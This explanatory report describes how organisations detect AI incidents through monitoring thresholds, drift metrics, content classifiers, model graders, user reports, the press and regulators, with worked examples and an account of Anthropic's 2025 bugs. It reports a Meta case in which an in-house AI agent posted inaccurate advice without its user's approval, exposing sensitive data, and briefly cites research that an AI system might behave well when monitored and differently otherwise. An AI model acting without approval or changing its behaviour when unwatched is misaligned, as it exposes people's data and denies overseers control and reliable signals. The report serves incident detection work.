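# How organisations find out about AI incidents: monitoring, testing, user reports, the press and regulators

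## What an AI incident is and how news of one reaches an organisation

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an artificial intelligence system causes harm. Examples include a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian and a chatbot costing a customer money by promising a refund the company does not give. Airlines, hospitals, law firms and AI developers all run systems that can fail in such ways, but they cannot stop a failure or repair the damage until someone on their staff hears of it. The news may come from a monitoring program, an employee, a customer, a journalist or a regulator. Each of these detection channels picks up some kinds of failure and misses others.

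### What counts as an incident

A common starting point is the definition used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as any event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads "directly or indirectly" to harm. It lists four kinds of harm: injury or damage to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. These include damage to mental health and, under property, a company's financial loss or lost reputation. Harm from deliberate misuse also counts, as does harm that occurs before release, for instance if a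 developer infringes copyright while training a model.

The words "directly or indirectly" mean that an event is still an AI incident when the harm happens because a person believed a system's wrong output and acted on it.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Perset and Aranda exclude near misses from "incident" and call them "AI hazards" instead. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compare the definitions now in use and note that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes near harm in its definition. They also raise the unsettled question of whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. A chatbot that gives 400 customers the same wrong answer could be counted as 1 incident or 400, so any count of incidents depends on this choice. Lawmakers use narrower terms, such as "serious incident"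 in the European Union's AI Act, and attach reporting duties only to those.

Detection is the point at which someone in the organisation, or a program it runs, picks up a sign that an incident may have happened. Triage is the first assessment of whether the sign is real, how serious it is and who should handle it. Escalation means passing the case, under a stated rule, to someone with more authority or a wider view. It helps to keep detection and triage separate, because an organisation can receive a good report and then triage it wrongly, though Sidhu and colleagues treat the first triage as part of detection.

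### Why a wrong answer is harder to notice than an outage

When an ordinary online service breaks, pages usually fail to load, error codes accumulate, and an engineer gets an alert. An AI system can fail while still answering at normal speed and in fluent sentences, with the fault in the content of its answers.

Pandey and Singh (2026), in *FailureAtlas*, divide failures into "loud" and "silent". They studied gateways, the software that passes an application's requests on to the models of several AI companies. A loud failure produces an error, a crash or an alert. In a silent one, the server returns the web's standard code for success and every health check passes, but the content is wrong. They found a silent failure while stress-testing a gateway. Two processes were handling the same conversation at once. Each read the conversation's history, added a turn, called the model and wrote the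 history back, and the later write erased the turn the earlier one had added. The model then answered from an incomplete history. Response times, error rates and server health all stayed normal. Pandey and Singh noticed only because they happened to be running a benchmark that scores how consistently a model keeps to its persona over a long conversation, and the scores dropped under heavy load. Their catalogue explains how such failures arise, but with only five entries, two of them silent, it is too small to show how common they are.

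People who read an AI system's output are often no better than automated checks at noticing its errors. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes the New York lawyer who in 2023 filed a brief citing six court cases that ChatGPT had invented. He did not catch them in his own review because an invented case name looks much like a real one. Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare after his trip, which the airline's policy did not allow. No part of the system compared the chatbot's statements with the policy, and a tribunal in British Columbia later held the airline liable.

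Users mostly don't complain when an AI system fails. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had an AI model label 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and it found some kind of failure in 62,557 of them. In 79% of the failed conversations, the user gave no sign of a problem. Another 12% of the failures were plainly visible and the rest were mixed, so a company that waits for complaints, corrections or angry words would catch about one failure in eight.

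That figure measures how seldom users object, not how many incidents occur, because "failure" here includes a plausible reply to a question the user did not quite ask, and most such replies presumably harmed nobody. Many of the conversations also consist of a single question and answer, which leaves the user little room to object. Among longer conversations, the invisible share falls to 50%. When Potts and Sudhof put 2,000 of the old prompts to newer models, the failure rate dropped from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but that was almost guaranteed because every test was a single exchange with no real user to object, so the drop in the failure rate is the more informative result.

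### The steps between a failure and a response

Before anyone can respond to an AI incident, five things have to happen in order: the failure occurs, it leaves a trace, someone sees the trace, someone recognises that an AI system was the cause, and the news reaches a person who can act. A case can be lost at any of these steps. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar funnel for the public databases that collect AI incidents, and most of it also applies to a single organisation.

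An incident may leave no trace. In Pandey and Singh's example, the erased turn was gone from the history, and the standard measurements gave no sign that it had existed. An organisation may also keep no transcripts, the stored records of what a model was asked, what it wrote and what it did. There are good reasons for this. Sidhu and colleagues note that logging user data raises privacy concerns, and that a company deploying a model may be unable to monitor everything its users feed into it. But without transcripts, the organisation has nothing to check a complaint against if one arrives three months later.

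An organisation may have a record of an incident that nobody has read. A company can store an exchange like the one between the Air Canada passenger and the chatbot for years without anyone opening it, because no measurement distinguishes it from thousands of correct ones.

An organisation can notice a problem without recognising that software caused it. The most damaging example is Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting software, which produced false shortfalls in branch accounts. The Post Office saw and logged the shortfalls, but it took the figures as true and blamed the people who ran the branches, more than 700 of whom were wrongly prosecuted. Bajaj counts Horizon among AI failures, which stretches the term, but a manager who reads a chatbot's false promise and assumes that a new employee made it is making the same mistake.

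News of the incident then has to reach the people responsible for the system. A call-centre worker who hears that the chatbot misquoted a price may refund the customer, close the ticket and never mention it to the team that runs the chatbot. The worker has solved the customer's problem and, without a rule for escalation, has no particular reason to do more.

Mengesha and colleagues stress that the losses at each step multiply. Suppose, to take invented figures, that each of the four steps after a failure passes on 80% of the cases that reach it. The organisation can then act on about 41% of failures (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41). If it perfects its record-keeping and leaves the other three steps alone, the share rises only to 51%.

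Some kinds of incident are also more likely to be lost than others. Mengesha and colleagues think a case is most likely to reach a public database if the harm is sudden, dramatic, obviously connected with AI, and done to an English-speaking person with the means to draw attention to it. As an example of a case likely to be missed, they imagine a credit-scoring model that marks down residents of certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. Each applicant sees only one refusal, no claimant has the money to pursue it, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone has identified the pattern. This is reasoning about public databases, not a measurement. The lender, unlike outsiders, has records of who was refused, but it would have to analyse them by postcode to see the pattern.

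### Meta, March 2026

A case at Meta, the owner of Facebook, went through all five steps, and quickly. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported it from internal messages and an incident report. A Meta software engineer had used an in-house AI agent, a program that can take actions as well as write text, to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer to the forum without the engineer's approval. As Futurism relates, another employee then acted on the advice, which was inaccurate, and for almost two hours engineers had access to sensitive company and user data that they had no permission to see. Meta ranked the event SEV1, the second-highest of its severity levels. (A severity level is a rank that settles whom an organisation calls in and how fast.)

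How Meta found out is less clear. The Information writes of a "major security alert", which could mean an automatic alarm or one raised by an employee. Futurism and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* both report how long the incident lasted and how it was ranked, but not who discovered it. The time to detect, meaning the time between the start of a failure and the organisation learning of it, is therefore unknown. It was at most two hours if the access closed because somebody had noticed it.

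AI's involvement must have been easy to recognise, since a label marked the post as AI-generated. Meta nevertheless attributed the error to the humans. Its spokesperson said that the agent had only answered a question, that the employee dealing with it knew it was a bot, and that the engineer who followed the advice could have avoided the trouble by knowing better or making other checks. The OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, attributes the exposure to the agent, which it describes as acting without approval and giving inaccurate advice. Both accounts fit the reported facts. The engineer's part doesn't affect whether this was an AI incident under Perset and Aranda's definition, because indirect harm is enough.

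Whether there was harm is more debatable. Meta said nobody had mishandled user data, and The Decoder reports no evidence that anyone exploited the access. Someone who thinks exposure alone does no damage would call this a near miss. The label also affects how a company responds, since one that files such a case under human error may retrain the engineer and leave the agent free to post.

### The five channels

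The routes by which news arrives run from the inside of the organisation to the outside.

1. Automated monitoring. Software measures the running system, for instance its error rate or the share of outputs that a filter flags, and raises an alarm when a value crosses a set limit.
2. Internal testing. Staff run the system on tasks with known answers, go back through past records, or tell a colleague that something looks wrong.
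3. Reports from users and other outsiders. These come from customers, from people whom the system affected without their ever using it, and from independent researchers.
4. Media exposure. A journalist calls for comment, or the organisation reads about its own failure in the news. The OECD built its monitor on press reports because, according to the OECD's *AI Incidents*, many other incidents never become public.
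5. Regulatory inquiry. An authority with legal powers asks what happened, often because somebody has complained to it.

Sidhu and colleagues suggest why an organisation can't rely on doing only the first of these very well. The signs of harm are scattered across partner companies, cloud providers and the developers who build applications on other firms' models, so none of them can see all the signs. Suppose a hospital buys a note-taking tool from a small vendor, which rents its model from a large AI developer. The developer knows that it changed the model on Tuesday, the vendor knows that its notes have become shorter, a doctor knows that one patient's allergy is missing from the record, and the patient knows about the rash. Any of the four could report something, but none of them alone has reason to suspect the model change.

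Sidhu and colleagues write that when a harm is spread thinly over many people, the developer and the organisation using the system may both be unable to detect it. In that case, a report from someone affected is the only way to find out. They add that other high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, but no widely adopted system does so for AI, so many warnings that come without harm are missed.

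Most incidents in the public record were found through channels outside the organisation. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) covers 480 incidents, of which internal monitoring detected only 24, or 5%. The true share is probably higher, because failures that a company catches early and fixes in private seldom get into a public collection.

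## Automated monitoring: signals, thresholds and false alarms

Companies used automated monitoring on websites and payment systems long before they ran AI models, and much of the technology is the same. Monitoring an AI system mostly involves measuring four things: whether the service responds and how fast, shifts in its inputs and outputs, the share of content that a classifier flags as harmful, and the scores that a second model gives to sampled outputs.

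### From a log entry to an alert

A monitor works from logs. For each message a customer sends to a chatbot, the logs can include the time, the model version, the application that sent the message, how long the answer took and the status code the server returned. Some organisations also keep the text of the messages, as far as privacy rules allow, and the scores from their content filters. A monitor can also send the system a small request at regular intervals and check that an answer comes back.

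A single log entry means little, so a program combines entries into measures such as the share of calls that failed in the past hour. The monitor raises an alarm when a measure reaches a set value, called the alert threshold. Every threshold needs a window, the period over which the program counts entries.

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a real monitoring rule from Microsoft, with the services' names replaced. If more than 4% of a service's calls to the services it depends on fail over 60 minutes, the monitor marks the service "Unhealthy" and opens a high-severity incident. The alert's title names the service and the region, and its body lists the failures by type: 52 failed calls to one other service, 13 timeouts, a few smaller items, and 6 failed logins with a note that the application's secret keys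 had expired. An engineer can identify the expired keys as the cause from the alert itself, which also links to a troubleshooting guide.

The last step is to deliver the alert to someone who can act on it. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter in the company's handbook for engineers who keep its services running, distinguishes a page, which interrupts the engineer on call at any hour, from a ticket, which can wait until the next working day. (An SLO, or service level objective, is a target such as "99.9% of requests succeed over 30 days".) How fast the damage is growing determines whether a page or a ticket goes out. Flags on harmful content need a different reader, someone who can judge a conversation. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety frameworks of eleven AI developers and found that about half describe a dedicated set-up for incident response, including internal teams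 that review alerts.

### What a lower threshold or a shorter window does

Chen and colleagues note that a lower threshold or a shorter window would make the Microsoft monitor more sensitive but could produce more false alarms, which are alerts with no real incident behind them. An invented example compares two services. The first is quiet, with 100 calls an hour, of which 1% fail at random even when nothing is wrong. The second gets so many calls that chance hardly matters, and its failure rate suddenly jumps from 1% to 6%.

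| Rule | False alarms on the quiet service | Time until the alarm on the busy service |
|---|---|---|
| Over 4% in 60 minutes | about one in 12 days | 36 minutes |
| Over 2% in 60 minutes | about two a day | 12 minutes |
| Over 4% in 5 minutes | about 22 a day | 3 minutes |

(The false alarms count each separate hour or five minutes once. A monitor that recalculates every minute would raise somewhat more.)

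The short window does badly on the quiet service because five minutes there contain only about eight calls, so a single failure produces a 12% failure rate. On the busy service, the long window is slow to detect mild faults because it averages the new failures with the good calls from before the fault. If every call fails, the 60-minute average passes 4% within about three minutes, but a fault that raises the failure rate to 3.5% never sets off Microsoft's rule.

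Google's chapter gives examples of a rule that alerts too often and one that misses serious failures. Suppose a service promises that 99.9% of requests will succeed, and its monitor sends an alert whenever more than 0.1% fail in any ten minutes. Engineers could get 144 alerts a day, ignore every one, and still keep the promise. If they instead require the errors to last ten minutes before the monitor sends an alert, a service that fails completely for five minutes out of every ten never triggers one.

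Google recommends measuring, over several time windows, how much a service uses of its error budget, the number of failures that its target permits in 30 days. The monitor pages someone if the service uses 2% of that budget in one hour or 5% in six hours, and files a ticket if it uses 10% in three days. Each rule also checks a window one twelfth as long, so that the alert stops soon after the fault does. People choose all these numbers. *Monitoring Distributed Systems* reports that Google's engineers avoid systems that try to learn thresholds automatically.

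The scheme needs enough traffic to give a meaningful failure rate. If a service receives ten requests an hour, one failure puts its hourly failure rate at 10%. Many specialised AI tools have similarly little traffic, such as one that reads a few dozen scans a day in a single hospital. Google suggests sending artificial requests to such a service or pooling several small services into one measurement, but either method can hide a fault. Artificial requests that succeed make the failure rate look lower than it is for real users, and in a pool of ten services the complete failure of one may look minor.

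### Shifts in inputs and outputs

A service can answer every call on time while the questions people ask it, or the answers it gives, change a great deal. Engineers call such a change drift, and they look for it by comparing recent data with a baseline from a period when the system worked well. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI). To calculate it, sort the data into categories, and let p be a category's share in the baseline and q its share now. Then

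PSI = the sum, over all categories, of (p − q) × ln(p ÷ q)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Identical shares give zero, and any difference adds something positive. Suppose an airline's chatbot gets three kinds of question.

| Question | Baseline (p) | This week (q) | (p − q) × ln(p ÷ q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookings | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Baggage | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Refunds | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
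| Total | | | 0.063 |

According to Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, industry usually treats a PSI under 0.10 as little change, 0.10 to 0.25 as moderate change, and anything higher as a change that needs action. By that standard, the mix of questions the airline receives has changed little, although refund questions have gone up by half. Even if refund questions had doubled from 20% to 40%, with bookings at 35% and baggage at 25%, the PSI would have reached only 0.20.

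Ba objects that these bands have no statistical justification, since the chance of a false alarm depends on the number of categories and the amount of data. Ba instead uses a method from earlier work by Yurdakul and Naranjo, which multiplies the PSI by nm/(n + m), where n and m are the two sample sizes, and compares the result with a standard statistical distribution (chi-squared). With three categories, the result exceeds about 6 by chance only one time in twenty. If the airline has 100 questions from each period, the result is 50 × 0.063 = 3.1, which could easily be chance. With 10,000 from each, it is about 315, far too high to be chance.

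The calibrated rule is too sensitive when samples are very large. With a million questions in each sample, a PSI of 0.00002 counts as a detection, so a big company would get alerts about shifts too small for anyone to care about. The test can show that something changed, but a person still has to decide how large a change matters. PSI is also undefined when a category is empty in one of the samples, because the formula then divides by zero or takes the logarithm of zero. This can happen when customers start asking a new kind of question, which an airline would want to know about. Ba recommends a related measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which stays defined in that case.

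*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) shows how often the usual PSI alarm limit of 0.2 produces false alarms. Singh simulated 30 days of monitoring on census-type records and drew each day's batch from the same data as the baseline, so every alarm was false. The PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on 29 days with 100, on about 12 with 150 and on 1.6 with 200. There were no alarms with 300 or more. Ba's formula explains the pattern. With ten categories and 50 records, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.18, and any of the 14 columns in Singh's data could exceed the limit.

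Singh then shifted people's ages by 5 to 20 years to test which detectors caught the change. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, an old statistical method for comparing two distributions, did best, raising almost no false alarms and catching up to 90% of the days with drift. A method called maximum mean discrepancy also raised hardly any false alarms, but at its default settings it missed nearly every real shift, so a monitor that raises no alarms may not be working. The test used one data set and one kind of injected change, so the ranking may not hold for other data, such as chatbot traffic.

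Pooling can also hide drift. *REDNET-ML* (2026) describes a model that estimates the risk of harmful algal blooms for plants along the coast of Oman. When its developers compared the model's 2025 scores with those from 2017 to 2024, the PSI at individual plants was between 1.4 and 5.2, but the figure for all plants together could be as low as 0.79 because differences between plants averaged out. Even the pooled figure was far above the usual limit, but with a weaker shift it might have fallen below, which is a reason to measure each segment (a plant, a hospital, a language, a product version) separately.

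Even a correct drift alert doesn't establish that anything is wrong. The refund questions may have gone up because of a strike, and the chatbot may be answering them well. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) makes this point about software that reads scans, where drift matters only as far as it affects the model's performance. A hospital needs to set its threshold before the drift happens, but it can only work out the best threshold afterwards. The paper set a limit of 10 on its own drift score in advance, then compared it with the limit that would have been best in hindsight. The two matched under three of the four definitions of when the drift had begun. This is encouraging, but the result comes from only one monitor.

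### Classifiers that flag harmful content

A classifier is a model that sorts content into classes, here harmful and harmless. It gives each conversation a score and flags those that score above a set threshold. When harmful conversations are rare, even a good classifier can flag more harmless conversations than harmful ones.

Suppose a chatbot has one million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier that catches 90% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 90 harmful conversations and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is a real case. If the company raises the threshold so that the classifier catches only 50% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.01% of the rest, it will flag 50 harmful conversations and about 100 harmless ones. About a third of the flags are then real, but the classifier misses 50 harmful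 conversations a day instead of 10.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations flagged | 90 | 50 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 9,999 | 100 |
| Share of flags that are real | 0.9% | 33% |
| Harmful conversations missed | 10 | 50 |
| Review time at two minutes a flag | 336 hours | 5 hours |

The strict setting cuts the daily reading from about 42 people working eight hours each to one person working a morning. It also leaves 40 more harmful conversations a day unreviewed. Missing them is probably acceptable if they involve rude language, but probably not if they involve someone planning a killing.

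Few of the flags are correct because the base rate, the frequency of harmful conversations, is low. Harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by 9,999 to 1, so wrongly flagging even 1% of them produces far more false flags than there are harmful conversations. If the classifier caught all 100 harmful conversations and still wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones, the share of correct flags would rise only from 0.9% to 1.0%.

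Amazon's figures for 2025 show the same thing at full scale, in training data instead of conversations. Amazon scans material from the public web for known child sexual abuse images before training its models on it. In a letter to the US senator Chuck Grassley, the company reported that the scan had flagged 1,098,047 items and that human review later found 99.60% to be false positives. There were 4,376 confirmed cases. Engadget's article *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* quotes the company's explanation that it deliberately chose an "over-inclusive threshold".

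A threshold that flags many harmless pictures is reasonable for cleaning training data, because removing one by mistake does almost no harm. But Amazon had sent all the flagged items to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports, before people had reviewed them. It then had to retract 1,093,671 reports, as its transparency report for the year also states. A threshold that suits one use of a flag can be wrong for another, and much of the burden of these false alarms presumably fell on the center, which had no say in the threshold.

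Rare events are also hard to count. OpenAI warns in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that conversations showing signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking are so rare that small differences in measurement can significantly change the reported numbers. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* that the company estimated about 0.07% of weekly users showed signs of psychosis or mania, or some 560,000 people at the time. If a detector found all of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of everybody else, the estimate would be about 0.17%, more than double the true figure. A company monitoring that number could mistake a small change in its detector for a change in its users, or the reverse.

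Companies can partly avoid this trade-off by checking in layers. Sidhu and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which fast classifiers screen inputs and outputs during the conversation, slower and more expensive ones examine whatever the fast ones flag, and a periodic review of the pooled logs looks for patterns that both missed. In the invented example, suppose a second classifier gets the 10,089 flags from the sensitive setting, keeps 95% of the real ones and lets through 2% of the false ones. About 86 real cases and 200 false ones then reach the reviewers, who have roughly twice as much to read as under the strict setting but find 86 real cases instead of 50.

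The example assumes that the two classifiers make mistakes independently. Often they won't. If one flags a crime novelist's draft as a murder plan, the other may well do the same. The later layers also won't catch the ten conversations that the first classifier missed, unless the log review happens to find them.

### A second model that grades samples

Classifiers detect known kinds of bad content. To find answers that are merely wrong, unhelpful or odd, an organisation can have a second language model grade outputs against written criteria, then track the average mark and raise an alarm when it falls. Practitioners call this "LLM as a judge". Grading every answer would take at least one extra model call each, so most organisations would grade only a sample.

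The size of the sample limits what the grader can find. Suppose it marks 3% of answers as bad on a normal day, and a faulty update raises the true rate to 4%. In a sample of 1,000, the count of bad answers would rise from about 30 to about 40, but it normally varies by about five from day to day, so no one could be sure that anything was wrong. In a sample of 10,000, it would rise from 300 to 400, with a normal variation of about 17, and the fault would be obvious the same day. Neither sample would reliably catch rare harms. If 100 conversations in a million are harmful, a sample of 1,000 contains none of them on nine days out of ten.

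Chen and colleagues list three ways of detecting bad output automatically: asking a model to judge itself, training another model on examples that people have labelled, and asking the same question several times to see whether the answers agree. They consider none of them cheap or fully effective. Their incidents end in February 2024, and automatic graders have presumably improved a good deal since then. But even a better grader can miss a false answer if it has no facts to check it against. The Air Canada chatbot's promise of a refund after the trip was polite, clear and plausible, and a grader would have given it a high mark unless it also had the airline's fare rules.

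In the survey by Sidhu and colleagues, six of the eleven developer frameworks explicitly describe monitoring model outputs, and the other five are vague about it. The survey covers only public documents, so some developers with vague frameworks may do more monitoring than they describe.

### What practitioners told NIST

In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the fullest account so far of what people who run such monitors struggle with. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on three workshops held in 2025 with federal agencies, companies and academics, and on 87 papers. They sort monitoring into six categories, each with a guiding question:

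- functionality: does the system still work as intended?
- operations: does the infrastructure deliver a steady service?
- human factors: is the output good, and is the system transparent to the people who use it?
- security: can attackers exploit it or users misuse it?
- compliance: does it follow the relevant laws and rules?
- large-scale impacts: what does it do to people's wellbeing more widely?

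Service health fits under operations, and drift fits under functionality. Content classifiers mostly serve security, and a grader covers parts of functionality and human factors. Compliance and large-scale impacts have no signal as ready-made as these. Rao and colleagues report that metrics for benefits to people hardly exist yet, and that many organisations do not check whether users are breaking their terms of service.

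The complaints about functionality concern the basic requirements of any alert. Participants asked how to establish a baseline and how far a system may deviate from it before someone has to act. They also lacked data with known correct answers, without which nobody can work out what share of a grader's marks are right or whether a drift alert came with a fall in quality. Labels from live use are often late, expensive or missing. On the operations side, logs are scattered over many machines and services, so putting together the history of one conversation can take a lot of work.

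Some of the gaps are organisational. One participant said it was unclear what the plan was once a monitor had detected an anomaly. Others mentioned cost, a shortage of qualified staff, and customers who won't pay for monitoring as an extra feature. It is also unclear how human labellers and the models that grade examples should share the work as a system grows, because people can't keep up with live traffic. Participants disagreed or were unsure about basic matters such as who should do the monitoring and how often.

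Under security, Rao and colleagues cite research warning that an AI system might behave well when it is aware of being monitored and differently when it thinks detection is unlikely. A threshold on observed behaviour is then less useful, because the system changes its behaviour in response to monitoring. This makes the problem harder than faulty keys or overloaded servers, which don't react to being monitored.

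These are problems that informed people worry about. NIST did not measure how many organisations have each one, and the staff who wrote the report worked from notes, not recordings. The practitioners who chose to attend are unlikely to be worse at monitoring than everyone else, so the gaps are probably at least as wide outside that group.

### Where monitors do well and where they stop

Automated monitoring is the fastest way to detect failures that a monitor can measure directly. In Google's example, a rule with a ten-minute window detects a total outage in 0.6 seconds. Monitors also run at night and on holidays, and they cover every request, which human reviewers could not do at a million conversations a day.

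Automated alerts can also name the broken part. In Microsoft's generative-AI services, where monitors raised most of the incidents, 90.7% of those incidents went to the right team at the first attempt, while 14.3% of the incidents people reported had to move to another team. Chen and colleagues put this down to titles like the one in the printed rule, which contain the name of the failing service. Engineers also resolved the monitors' incidents faster, partly because these often came with a troubleshooting guide. Some of that speed must come from the kind of failure, though, since an expired key is easier to detect automatically and to fix than a model that has begun to write nonsense.

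Of the incidents that monitors raised in those services, 11.0% were false alarms, against 3.8% in Microsoft's other cloud services. These false alarms wasted engineers' time and delayed work on real incidents. The rate was still far below the 99.60% in Amazon's scan. Failed calls are fairly common and software can simply count them, whereas harmful content is rare and has to be identified by a model that can misclassify it.

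Monitors detect only the kinds of problem they are set up to measure. Chen and colleagues found about 26 different monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors detected in generative-AI services, compared with 74 in other services. They explain that many of the generative-AI monitors had been adapted from tools for other kinds of cloud service. Users, rather than monitors, often reported bad output.

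Automated monitoring also misses any system it isn't connected to. Participants in the NIST workshops said they could not see what outside applications did with their data, or how trustworthy those applications were. Some employers did not know which AI systems their staff were using, because people with access to an approved tool still asked a chatbot certain questions through a personal account or on their own phone. If an employee acts on a wrong answer from one of those exchanges, the employer has no log of it and so no data to set a threshold on.

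## Failures that monitoring misses

On 27 November 2026, requests to Claude Fable 5.2, a model made by the AI developer Anthropic, produced more errors than usual. According to Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), the company posted its first notice at 10:34 and had a fix in place by 10:40. An earlier problem took a month to fix. In August 2025, Anthropic began sending some requests to the wrong servers, which gave worse answers without producing errors.

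### What makes a failure silent

A silent failure is one during which every monitor in use shows normal values. Bajaj calls this "evaluation blindness" and defines it formally. A failure is silent if every measurement the organisation makes of the system, such as error rates, response times and quality scores, has the same spread of values as when the system is healthy, within a stated tolerance.

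A fault that is obvious at one company can be silent at another. The gateway fault that Pandey and Singh found, for example, would have been silent at a company that did not also score the quality of the answers.

Bajaj points out that existing monitors will never detect a silent failure. Such a failure comes to light only when someone adds a monitor, the harm becomes visible elsewhere, or a person reads the outputs. Bajaj counts about half of 36 public incidents as silent.

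Bajaj calls a silent failure "incidental" if some measurement of the available signals would have shown it but nobody had installed that measurement. For example, a chatbot might give out customers' phone numbers when the company has never set up a filter for personal data in its answers. Such filters exist, so the company can install one. A failure is "structural" if no measurement of the available signals could show it. More monitors of the same kind won't help, so the organisation needs a new source of information, such as people who compare the system's answers with what users wanted.

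The boundary between structural and incidental failures is not always clear. Bajaj's main example of a structural failure is an incorrect formula in an open-source library for training language models. The usual measures of training progress kept improving despite the error, which a contributor found by comparing the code with the published method. But Bajaj also lists an audit of the numbers inside the formula as a way to find the error. Anyone running the library could have done that audit, which suggests that the failure was incidental. Few failures look structural once somebody has found them. Bajaj judges most of the deployment failures from model drift, faulty integration and poor evaluation to be incidental.

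### Three bugs at Anthropic in 2025

Early in August 2025, users began to complain that Claude was giving worse answers. Anthropic could not at first tell these complaints from the normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation late in the month and found three separate bugs, which Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes. (A postmortem is a written account, after an incident, of what happened, why, and why nobody found it sooner.)

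The routing error came first, on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to Anthropic's model Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August a routine change in how the company spread its load sent many more requests to those servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. The routing was "sticky", meaning that once a wrong server had answered a user, it was likely to get that user's next messages too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, in this period had at least one message misrouted. Some of them got a long run of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

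On 25 August, a faulty setting on one type of server began to corrupt the model's output. The model occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions, or made obvious syntax errors in code. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The compiler bug was the hardest to understand. When a language model writes, it calculates a probability for each possible next word and picks from the most likely. Anthropic used a fast approximate method to find the most likely words, and on some servers it occasionally returned completely wrong results. A December 2024 workaround for a related fault had accidentally hidden this problem until late August, when the company removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the underlying cause. The same prompt could then work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug behaved differently when engineers turned on debugging tools.

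Anthropic checks changes with evaluations (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), spot checks and canary releases, which give a change to a small group of users first. None of these showed what users were seeing. The company says this is partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A model that writes a bad line of code, gets an error and corrects the line still passes the task, although the user has a worse experience. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. It has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems, because a test that doesn't go through the same routing as users' requests can't detect routing errors.

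Two other obstacles slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic's privacy rules limit when engineers may read conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback, so engineers often could not look at the bad answers. Each bug also caused different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with a standard load-balancing change made the same day.

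### How a small fault disappears in an average

Noise matters so much here because the fault touched so few requests. Anthropic has not published how much worse the misrouted answers were, so the following calculation assumes a figure. Suppose a grader passes 80% of answers from a healthy system, and the pass rate falls by 20 points, to 60%, for misrouted requests. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the pass rate over all traffic is

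0.992 × 80% + 0.008 × 60% = 79.84%

which is a drop of 0.16 points. To detect a drop of size d by comparing answers from before and after a change, the number of graded answers needed in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the normal pass rate, here 0.8. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real drop.

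| Answers graded | Pass rate | Drop | Graded answers needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic, 0.8% misrouted | 79.84% | 0.16 points | about 980,000 |
| All traffic, 16% misrouted | 76.8% | 3.2 points | about 2,450 |
| Misrouted requests only | 60% | 20 points | about 63 |

(The formula assumes that results vary equally in both groups. Using each group's own variation gives about 984,000, 2,590 and 79.)

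The number of answers needed to detect the fault is inversely proportional to the square of the share of requests misrouted. When that share rose 20-fold, from 0.8% to 16%, the number needed fell by a factor of 400. An evaluation of a few thousand answers could have found the fault in the worst hour but had almost no chance in the three weeks before it. A canary release would have had the same problem, because at a misrouted share of 0.8%, a canary group of 10,000 requests would contain only about 80 misrouted ones.

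This also helps explain why users noticed first. Someone whose conversation stayed on a wrong server got nearly all their answers from the affected segment, and a heavy user can receive 63 answers in a day or two.

The company could have done the same by recording which type of server produced each graded answer. About 8,000 answers picked at random would include some 64 misrouted ones, enough to compare with the rest, whereas the comparison over all traffic needs nearly two million. But the company would have had to guess in advance that the type of server mattered. An organisation that splits its results by 20 different properties makes 20 comparisons, and at a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Tightening the rate for each comparison to 0.25% brings the overall chance back to about 5% and raises the number of answers needed per group from 63 to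 about 120, which is still a small number.

The results depend heavily on the assumption that misrouted answers are 20 points worse. If they were only 5 points worse, every number in the last column would be 16 times larger, so the segment would need about 1,000 graded answers and all traffic about 16 million.

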